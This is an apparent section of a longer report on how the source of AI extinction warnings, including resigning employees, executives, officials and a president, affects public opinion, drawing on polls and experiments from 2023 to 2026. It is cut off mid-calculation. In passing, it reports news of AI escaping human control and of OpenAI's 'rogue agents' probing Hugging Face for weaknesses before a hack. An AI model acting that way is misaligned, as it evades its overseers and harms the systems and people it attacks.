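An employee who resigns to warn the public has much of a chief executive's inside knowledge and usually gives up a salary to speak. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, said it was "not a marketing stunt". For a listener like Tom, a resignation lowers f, the chance of hearing the warning if there is no danger, because the speaker no longer has a job that depends on the company's sales.

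Former employees can have their own motives. They may be angry with a manager, want attention, plan to start a competing firm, or still own shares in the company they criticise. Serazio counts even Coxon's warning as part of the industry's sales pitch, so leaving a company doesn't completely remove suspicion about a speaker's motives.

Employees who stay face more suspicion about their motives. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely described this as either a public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing" before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Listeners should take Hubinger's warning more seriously if it hurt the company, because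 it then went against his employer's interests, but calculated marketing shouldn't change their views.

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of things going very badly, which is a broader outcome. The figures are close enough to suggest that people can be seriously alarmed without having a financial interest in an AI company. But Hinton and Amodei have read much of the same research and could be making the same mistake, so their similar estimates don't show that the alarm is justified.

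A single resignation is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because big companies have many employees. Suppose a company has 3,000 of them and poses no danger, but each still has a 1 in 3,000 chance of leaving in alarm in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/3,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The public would therefore hear from an alarmed former employee in most years even if nothing were wrong. Ten such resignations in a year would be very unlikely if nothing were wrong, unless the employees had influenced one another. Listeners rarely do this calculation, and one person's story may move them more than a count of resignations would.

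### Experiments that change the speaker

Researchers can measure how much the speaker matters by giving everyone the same message and randomly varying the name attached to it. In an experiment on AI and electricity, Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text to either a scientist or a news outlet. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points on a 200-point scale when attributed to a scientist. The average effect across both sources was 5.4 points, which implies about three points for the news outlet, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference of that size.

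The source made a statistically significant difference to only one answer, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to a traditional one. Chance alone would produce about one such result among more than a dozen questions.

This result is weak evidence that the speaker doesn't matter. The news version reported scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific expertise, and neither speaker was selling AI. A chief executive differs from a scientist much more than a journalist quoting one does. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner and colleagues on home heating, which compared four messengers who varied in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger again made no difference, but the framing had a substantial effect.

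*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an online experiment in China from April 2026 with 635 adults. Each saw a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo and had to keep it on screen for 40 seconds. The post appeared to come from one of six sources: AI companies, an AI system, scientists, governments, traditional media or popular online science commentators. It described either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk, which made 12 versions in all.

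Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. The public description includes the study's design but not its results, so it doesn't show whether people believed AI companies more or less than scientists. The list of measures includes no question about regulation.

The study could detect only fairly large differences between speakers. With about 106 people for each of the six sources, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between any two. Many effects of AI messages on policy views are at most a quarter of that size. The posts also came from AI companies in general, and people, especially Americans, might respond differently to a named executive who has a reputation and owns shares in the company.

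No published experiment has tested how warnings from AI company leaders affect support for regulation. The closest evidence comes from the focus groups that Engagious held in July 2026, where such warnings did little to persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. Engagious did not randomly assign some participants to hear from another speaker for comparison.

### When distrust is itself a reason for rules

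People can want more regulation after hearing a chief executive's warning about AI even if they don't believe it. Someone who thinks a company would frighten the public to raise its share price has a good reason to want outsiders to inspect its products. This is consistent with Bullock and colleagues' finding that distrust of AI companies is linked to support for a slowdown.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Distrust of technology company leaders can't explain all of that support, because 24% had some or a lot of trust in them and only 14% did not support the standards. At least 10% of American adults must therefore both trust the leaders and support the standards.

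Suspicion of technology companies can also reduce support for regulation. Someone who agrees with LeCun that companies use fear to shape the rules may oppose a safety law because a chief executive supports it. Which reaction is more common could depend on the rule, since a licence that only large companies can afford looks more self-serving than an inspection of the largest companies.

Researchers could attribute the same warning to a chief executive, a former employee or a university scientist, then ask participants how credible they find the speaker, how serious they think the danger is, and whether they support a specific rule, such as independent inspections. Participants might rate the chief executive least credible, even if the executive's warning raised support for inspections as much as the scientist's did.

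## Government officials as messengers

Government officials can help make rules for AI, while company leaders who warn about it can only ask for them. People may treat a new rule as a warning, since ordering safety checks on a product suggests that officials think something could be wrong with it. Officials also have to decide how much to admit about drawbacks and uncertainty. Elected officials belong to a party, so some listeners will agree or disagree with them before thinking about the danger.

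### When a precaution sounds like a warning

In August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced AI models before their release, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). A voter who hears about the review might feel safer because someone is checking the models, or might think the models must be dangerous if they need checking.

European governments faced the same problem with mobile phones in the early 2000s. Scientists had found no clear evidence that radio waves from phones and masts damaged health, but could not rule it out. Several governments recommended precautions, partly to calm the public.

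Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions have that effect. In October 2003, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text about "electrosmog", a name for the electromagnetic fields around phones and masts. Everyone read that, according to an international commission, existing exposure limits protected the public adequately. About a quarter read nothing more about protection. The others also read about one of three precautions:

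- the commission's advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible
- demands from local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals
- Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, by roughly half a standard deviation when converted from the published statistics. The type of precaution made no clear difference, even between a tenfold tightening of the limits and a vague recommendation. Before reading the text, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including crime and nuclear power, so it is unlikely that the more anxious people had ended up in the precaution groups by chance.

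In a second experiment, with 84 people, some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. These participants had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, but did not feel significantly more threatened. The difference in trust was again about half a standard deviation, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

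The wording may have contributed to both results. Participants read that the limits were adequate and then, after a "nevertheless" or a "however", that somebody wanted to go further, which sounds contradictory. A government might cause less alarm if it announced a precaution without first declaring everything safe, but Wiedemann and Schütz did not test this. A follow-up experiment, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, again found that precautions could raise perceived risk and did not increase trust.

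In 2000 the UK Department of Health issued a leaflet advising people to keep mobile calls short and to check how much energy the body absorbs from a handset. It also advised under-16s to make only essential calls. Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues (2007), in *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,742 people about the leaflet. Only 15% had come across it, and those who had were generally more concerned. People who were already worried may have been more likely to notice the leaflet.

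In a later study, *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 173 volunteers. For each piece of advice, between 50% and 60% said it slightly or greatly increased their concern. Yet most valued precaution in principle, and those whose concern had risen were no more likely than the others to plan to change how they used their phones.

*Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006) reports focus groups in which participants' trust in the people recommending a precaution affected how much they saw it as a sign of danger. Trust may likewise affect how people interpret AI precautions recommended by government officials, and two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

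An announcement about AI would probably raise perceived risk by less than the Innsbruck texts did. Many of the students may never have thought about electrosmog, whereas half of Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous would learn from news of a safety review only that the government is doing something, which could be a relief. The same news could unsettle someone who had thought of AI as a harmless way to write emails. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's worry before the announcement and compare how the more and less worried groups react. They would also have to measure perceived risk and anxiety separately, because the question about feeling threatened combines them.

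Officials who increased public concern about phones had failed at what they were trying to do. With AI, people who see more risk tend to want more regulation, so if a modest rule raised concern, it could also increase demand for stricter ones. That might disappoint an official who hoped a voluntary review would satisfy the public, while a campaigner might welcome the review as a first step. The phone experiments did not measure support for regulation, so they cannot show whether this would happen.

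### Admitting the drawbacks

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials had to decide whether to talk about the weaknesses of vaccines they wanted people to take. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of vague reassurance, openly stated good features and openly stated bad features in preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people. Half were Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

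Openness about the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers think openness is worth the immediate drop in acceptance because authorities will need the public's trust again, for the next dose or the next epidemic.

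Speakers can give a more balanced message without losing trust. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a British trial from April 2021 in which researchers rewrote messages promoting Covid vaccines to cover benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers found the balanced versions no less trustworthy than the originals, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

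The lesson for AI depends on what the official is promoting. A minister who promotes AI in hospitals and admits that it makes mistakes is in much the same position as the vaccine officials, and might lose some support for the technology but gain some trust. If a minister promoting a safety law admitted that it will delay useful products, then by analogy support for the law would fall a little and trust in the minister would rise.

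The extra trust probably wouldn't make up for the lost support, at least in the short run. In the AIMS survey, a difference of one standard deviation in trust in government went with 0.16 standard deviations more support for a slowdown. If openness raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and if the link were causal, support would rise by

0.2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations,

or about one percentage point for a policy that half the public supports. The case for openness about AI therefore rests more on honesty and on future warnings than on winning the current argument.

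The comparison between vaccines and AI rules could also be weaker because a person chooses whether to be vaccinated and would feel any side effects in her own body, while the drawbacks of an AI law fall on many people at once. Most of them would never know which products they had missed because of the law.

### Saying how uncertain a figure is

Officials may avoid mentioning uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

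The table combines the results of the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference, in standard deviations, between people who read about uncertainty and people who saw only the figure.

| What participants judged | Range of numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

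Expressing uncertainty as a numerical range barely affected trust in the source, while expressing it in words lowered trust in both the figure and the source, perhaps because readers who aren't given limits imagine a wider range than the true one.

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of a real article saw unemployment reported as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", and others saw only 3.9%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much.

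Estimates of AI risk vary far more than unemployment figures, but a wide range may not in itself reduce trust. In another of the experiments, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Including the range did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure, but giving it without the central estimate did. Officials reporting AI researchers' views on extinction might therefore do better to give the median of 5% and the spread of answers than to say that estimates vary widely.

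That advice assumes people treat forecasts like statistics. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about past events, which someone could in principle count. They note that people making decisions generally dislike uncertainty about the future, so people might react differently to a range for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Admitting uncertainty can also protect an official if things turn out badly. Stedtnitz et al. ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine did not reduce people's belief in the statistics or their willingness to take the vaccine. When the vaccine then proved worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in it. A labour minister who gives a range for the number of jobs AI might eliminate could benefit similarly, provided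 the actual losses fall within that range.

Officials can still alarm people by expressing uncertainty about whether a danger exists. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped saying that vaccines do not cause autism and began saying that a link could not be ruled out, although the research clearly points against one. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old wording, the new wording or neither. Those who read the new wording rated vaccines as riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated.

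Wiedemann and Schütz got a different result. They added a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about protection from electrosmog, and it had no measurable effect on how threatened people felt. They suggest that the sentence may have been too weak. It also described the doubts of unnamed scientists, while the CDC's wording came from the authority responsible for public health.

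"We can't rule it out" describes expert opinion on AI catastrophe more accurately than it describes the research on vaccines and autism, since many AI researchers put the chance well above zero. But people may react to the phrase similarly in both cases, because it leaves out how likely the harm is. Robert Böhm, who led the CDC study, says in a LISAvienna summary that officials who communicate uncertainty should always explain the overall state of the research and give a clear recommendation.

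### A risk, a reassurance and an instruction

In December 2026, British and US officials publicly confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects data online. The officials could not fully describe the danger. They played down the immediate danger and told organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The table sets out both countries' messages, as reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

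| Part of the message | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed risk | Discoveries affect some encryption now in use | The discovery is new and valid |
| Reassurance | No "immediate and widespread threat" | No immediate threat, and no need to worry about bank accounts |
| Instruction | The most sensitive networks should speed up the switch | Organisations should not treat existing deadlines as optional |

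The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive.

The phone experiments suggest that some people will pay more attention to the instruction than to the reassurance. The NSA (2026), which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive networks, advised the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to new encryption. This advice can make sense even without an immediate threat, because changing encryption takes years and spies can store messages now to decode later. A reader who saw only a headline would probably miss that explanation and think the advice contradicted the reassurance.

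But the instruction was mostly for organisations. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. In Witte's model, this gives the public an effective remedy that takes almost no effort, so they have less reason to deny the danger.

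The officials disclosed the problem but not its details. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and, Martin reports, referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The vaccine experiments tested vague good news, so they are an uncertain guide to how withholding the details of bad news affects trust. People may accept the secrecy if they think publishing the details would help attackers, but they may also suspect that the truth is worse than they have been told.

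Other speakers made it harder for officials to maintain calm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote after being briefed, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it."

The statements are only days old, and no published study has measured their effect on opinion. An experiment could tell one group only about the confirmed risk, add the reassurance for a second, and present all three parts to a third. Researchers would also need to ask what people conclude about AI, since some might want stricter rules for systems that can find such weaknesses, while others might be grateful that AI companies found them before criminals did.

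### Taking a side

Whitehouse is a technical official, and few people would know or care how he votes, but when a president talks about AI, supporters and opponents may respond to the speaker more than to the argument. A party cue is a signal from a political leader or party about which position to take. A voter with no time to study AI safety can rely on one by assuming that a politician she usually agrees with has reached the conclusion she would have. Such cues could matter a great deal for AI because about half of Americans don't yet agree with either party on it.

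An official's cue can also move the official's opponents in the opposite direction. If a president dismissed an AI rule and support for it fell ten points among his followers but rose ten points among an equal number of his opponents, the average treatment effect would be zero.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the message and its source in a preregistered experiment within a representative US survey. They measured support for regulation with attitude questions and with tasks closer to real behaviour. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs and the social effects of large language models. The Social Science Research Council's summary describes this design but not the results. Since none of the three topics is existential risk, the results would provide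 little evidence about how people respond when a politician dismisses the fear of extinction.

Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on the fear that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

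President Donald Trump has dismissed such fears. On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. The Times of Israel reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". His view probably does not explain the gap, because almost all of the change was among liberals. If conservatives had taken their view from Trump, their concern should have fallen, but it fell by only one point.

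Trump could still have influenced conservatives by keeping their concern from rising. Between 2023 and 2026 people in both groups could read about more capable AI systems, more warnings and more incidents. If these would have raised conservatives' concern by 19 points, as much as liberals' rose, then something held it down by

19 − (−1) = 20 points.

That would be much larger than the effect of single messages in experiments, though a president repeats a message more often than a researcher can. The calculation also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check from these figures.

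Liberals might also have become more worried about AI because Trump favours it. Or their concern might have little to do with his views on AI. A Democrat was president in 2023, and liberals may expect worse from any powerful technology when they distrust the government overseeing it. Some may have turned against AI companies as technology executives grew closer to Trump. The mix of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed.

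The timing of the change would help distinguish these explanations. A jump after Trump took office in January 2025 would point to politics, while a rise after a major AI incident would point to the news. Two polls three years apart cannot show which happened. The September 2026 remark came too late to explain a gap that opened earlier, although Trump and his allies may have given similar cues before.

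Whatever conservatives think about extinction, the Annenberg centre's summer survey found that most Republicans want more regulation of AI. Trump's own message was also mixed, because he told reporters in the same answer, "We could put guardrails."

Researchers could test how each part of that answer affects conservatives. One group would read a warning about AI followed by Trump's claim that such things won't happen, another would read the same warning followed by his remark about guardrails, and a third would read only the warning. If party cues matter, the claim should lower perceived risk and the remark about guardrails should raise support for regulation. Repeating the experiment with liberals would show whether they respond in the opposite direction.

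## Opinion before and after major public warnings, 2023 to 2026

When a warning about AI makes the news, researchers can't control who sees it as they can in a survey experiment, but pollsters can ask the public the same question before and afterwards to see whether the answers have changed. They have had two good opportunities to do this: a pair of open letters in spring 2023 and a run of warnings from inside the industry in September 2026.

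### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without calling for a specific policy.

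On 3 April, soon after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, almost six months after the extinction statement, the figures were 18% and 25%, a total of 43%. The margin of error on that three-point fall is about 2.3 points, and rather more after allowing for weighting and rounding. Concern may have fallen slightly or stayed level, and any rise was probably small.

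This comparison could miss the effect of either warning. The April poll came after the pause letter, so the 46% already includes any alarm the letter caused. Concern could also have jumped in June, just after the extinction statement, and faded by November.

Pew Research Center's measure of concern about AI in daily life, however, jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between those two surveys, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in that period. If the extinction statement had caused much of the rise, worry about extinction should have risen too, and YouGov's figures suggest that it did not. The pause letter is harder to rule out as a cause because YouGov has no data from before its release.

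In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that most US adults agreed with the statement on extinction risk from AI, but they may have held that view before they read it.

The letters did not lead many people to search online either, judging by the Google data that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. However, Google reports search interest relative to its peak, so a large spike, such as the one for "AI regulation" in August 2025, can make earlier interest look close to zero.

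Worry about extinction seems to have fallen further in 2024. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 US adults from late November and early December of that year, apparently using YouGov's wording, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov then found more Americans concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year. Concern was therefore rising well before the warnings of September 2026.

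### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Landymore quotes Coxon accusing Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The story grew when Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, gave his own odds of human extinction, which the BBC, CBS and the *Guardian* reported.

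On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling for slower development of advanced AI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the international agreements it proposed, from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
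- a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves

Amodei argued that the United States would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer.

By the next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, had backed the call, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless'* (2026). Other industry leaders joined them. This was unusual because these executives compete for the same customers and staff, and Musk and Altman have fought in public for years.

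The arguments that followed were mostly about whether a slowdown could happen. President Trump dismissed the fears and did not want the country to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for enormous share sales, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while its safety work continued. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law. Others wanted a law, including the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who said the country should "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (quoted in Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

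A person who followed the news that week heard about a resignation, an alarming estimate, a plan, a show of unity among rivals and a president's denial. Any poll taken afterwards measures the reaction to all of this news together.

### What pollsters found in the following month

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a *Politico* poll that the firm Public First ran online with 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. Seventeen per cent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Headlines gave the combined figure, 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

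Seventy per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Three years earlier, in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans had told YouGov they believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to a report by the radio station WIOD, *Poll* (2023). The two questions differ too much to compare the levels of concern, but the change in wording is less likely to explain why the gap between the parties reversed. The gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's figures moved in the same direction.

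Other polls followed within days. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. If interviews began at least a week before publication, some people answered after Coxon's resignation but before Amodei's essay. The *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September took place entirely after both. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans in that poll called AI's risks very serious.

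A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, after a month of news about AI escaping human control, found that 73% of US adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. The 74% would be the better figure to track, because the 91%, like the 86% support for independent safety standards, leaves little room for an increase.

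In an AP-NORC poll in early October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Around eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

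In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as some of the warnings. But unease had also been growing before then, and Ipsos (2026) had already previewed data showing record anxiety about technology. Even so, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that autumn that half of Britons used AI every week.

### Different questions, different answers

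It is tempting to line up the polls on extinction and look for the moment when the public took fright.

| When | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% of adults said somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% of voters said likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% of adults said at least moderate |
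| September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% of adults said somewhat or very concerned |

(The questions are paraphrased. The October 2025 figure comes from a YouGov survey for Yahoo that SmarterArticles describes, and the next from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.)

The table is weak evidence of a trend because the survey questions differed. A real trend would mean that fear of extinction halved in eight months and then more than doubled in four. Hardly anyone would believe the drop, and the rise deserves the same suspicion. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might, without changing her mind, call it unlikely, call the risk moderate, and say she is very concerned.

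The questions on speed are more alike, but they still don't form a series. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found 63% in February. In May, the figure was 71% in an *Economist*/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's 64% is five points above the January figure and seven below the May figure, so a writer could use it to argue that the September warnings alarmed people or that they reassured them, depending on which poll it is compared with. All four figures are also consistent with no change in opinion during the year.

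The answer options can matter even more. When *Politico* asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many of the people who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

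CNN's poll shows how a missing middle option can look like a wave of fear. KSTE's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026) reports that 75% of Americans felt "fear and concern" about AI's growth and 25% felt "hope and excitement". In Pew's June survey 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% felt both equally. Suppose CNN had asked the same people in June and the middle group had to pick a side. To reach 75%, concern would need another 23 points, or

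23 / 37 ≈ 62%

of that group. If about six in ten of the people with mixed feelings leaned towards concern, CNN would have got its result three months before anyone resigned.

### The same question asked twice

Very few questions survive the rule that the wording must match. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys provide only a snapshot. News organisations tend to commission polls about extinction after extinction makes the news, when it is too late to ask what people thought before. These are the main national comparisons that do match:

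| Question | Before | After | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Both 2023 letters |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | Extinction statement |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | September 2026 warnings |

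Quinnipiac's two-point fall is too small to distinguish from chance. Two polls of 1,000 people each would have to differ by more than four points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. The larger change came earlier, as Quinnipiac had reported in March that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good.

Yet YouGov described concern as rising quickly in the same month. Both can be right, because a warning about extinction gives people no obvious reason to change their view of AI in their daily lives. Someone can think AI is a serious danger to the world and still find it useful at work. Jain's and SmarterArticles' figures show how easily people separate the danger of extinction from their everyday concerns and experience. A quarter of voters in June thought AI extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two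 issues. In October 2025, when most adults thought AI could well destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

Quinnipiac's question also cannot register people who become more worried without changing sides. Suppose 53 people in 100 expect more harm than good, and that 25 of them call AI's risks very serious while the other 28 call them somewhat serious. A frightening month moves 12 of the 28 up to "very serious". A pollster who reports that answer will see it go from 25% to 37%, a rapid rise by any standard. One who asks only whether AI does more harm than good will get 53% again. (These numbers are invented.)

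The pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Quinnipiac telephones a random sample, while YouGov (2026) selects people from an opt-in online panel to resemble the population. Coxon's warning began as a thread on X, so people who join an online panel may be more likely to have seen it. This is a guess, and the difference between the questions explains the results well enough without it.

The Quinnipiac comparison suggests that the warnings did not turn people against AI altogether, but it provides little evidence about fear of extinction, the subject of the warnings.

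### Why the calendar cannot isolate a warning

Even a perfect match of wording leaves the question of cause. The change between two polls has several parts:

observed change = effect of the warnings + effect of other events + existing trend + chance.

Matching the words removes only the errors that come from changing them.

Other events in September 2026 may also have influenced opinion. On 15 September *The Express Tribune* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a body for AI standards, and the next day it reported that OpenAI's rogue agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the major hack. A Quinnipiac respondent who was afraid of AI agents might have been thinking of the hack and never have heard of Coxon. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue agents but not the resignation. The midterm campaign was also under way, and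 candidates in prominent races were arguing about data centers.

Unease was already growing before September, so comparing polls from before and after the warnings can overstate their effect. Gallup (2026) found 79% of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up from 73% a year earlier, with a rise of 13 points among adults under 30. Suppose that concern stood at 40% in March and was rising by one point a month. It would reach 46% in September without any warnings. If a poll taken after the warnings found 49%, a writer comparing it with March would credit the warnings with nine points, when they could have added at most three. Estimating the trend requires several earlier polls with the same wording, and most AI questions have one or none.

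The mix of people who use AI has also been changing. If frequent use makes people worry, the spread of chatbots would raise national concern even without Amodei's warnings. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools fairly or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But the frequent users were probably different to begin with, because Haslberger and colleagues found that using ChatGPT made people less inclined to see AI as a threat to humanity.

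The hardest problem is that the developments that prompt warnings can also frighten the public directly. An employee resigns, or a chief executive writes an essay, partly because AI systems have become more capable or have done something alarming. A poll could then show concern rising after the warning even if nobody had heard it. Polls can also understate a warning's effect. A president who expects a warning to change minds may respond within a day, and if the warning and the response both have large but opposite effects, polls will show only a small net change.

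Shortening the time between surveys makes it easier to link a change in opinion to a particular event. On 10 September, two days after the resignation and two days before the essay, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. If YouGov had asked again on 14 September, other news would have had only four days to affect the answers, although the effects of the essay and the replies to it would still have been mixed together. A pollster already running a survey could do better by inviting people on randomly chosen days. Those who answered on 11 September would then resemble those who answered on 13 September, so a sudden difference between their answers would be good evidence that something in those two days had changed opinion.

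### What a panel would add

A panel survey could show some things that separate polls cannot, such as whether Democrats became more worried while Republicans followed Trump and became less worried. If most of the newly worried were already uneasy in the summer, the warnings mainly strengthened existing concern.

The gain in precision is easy to work out. When two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the margin of error on the average change shrinks to √(1 − ρ) of what it would be with two separate samples of the same size. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's question on AI's effect on the country, where the correlation was 0.64, the margin is

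√(1 − 0.64) = 0.6

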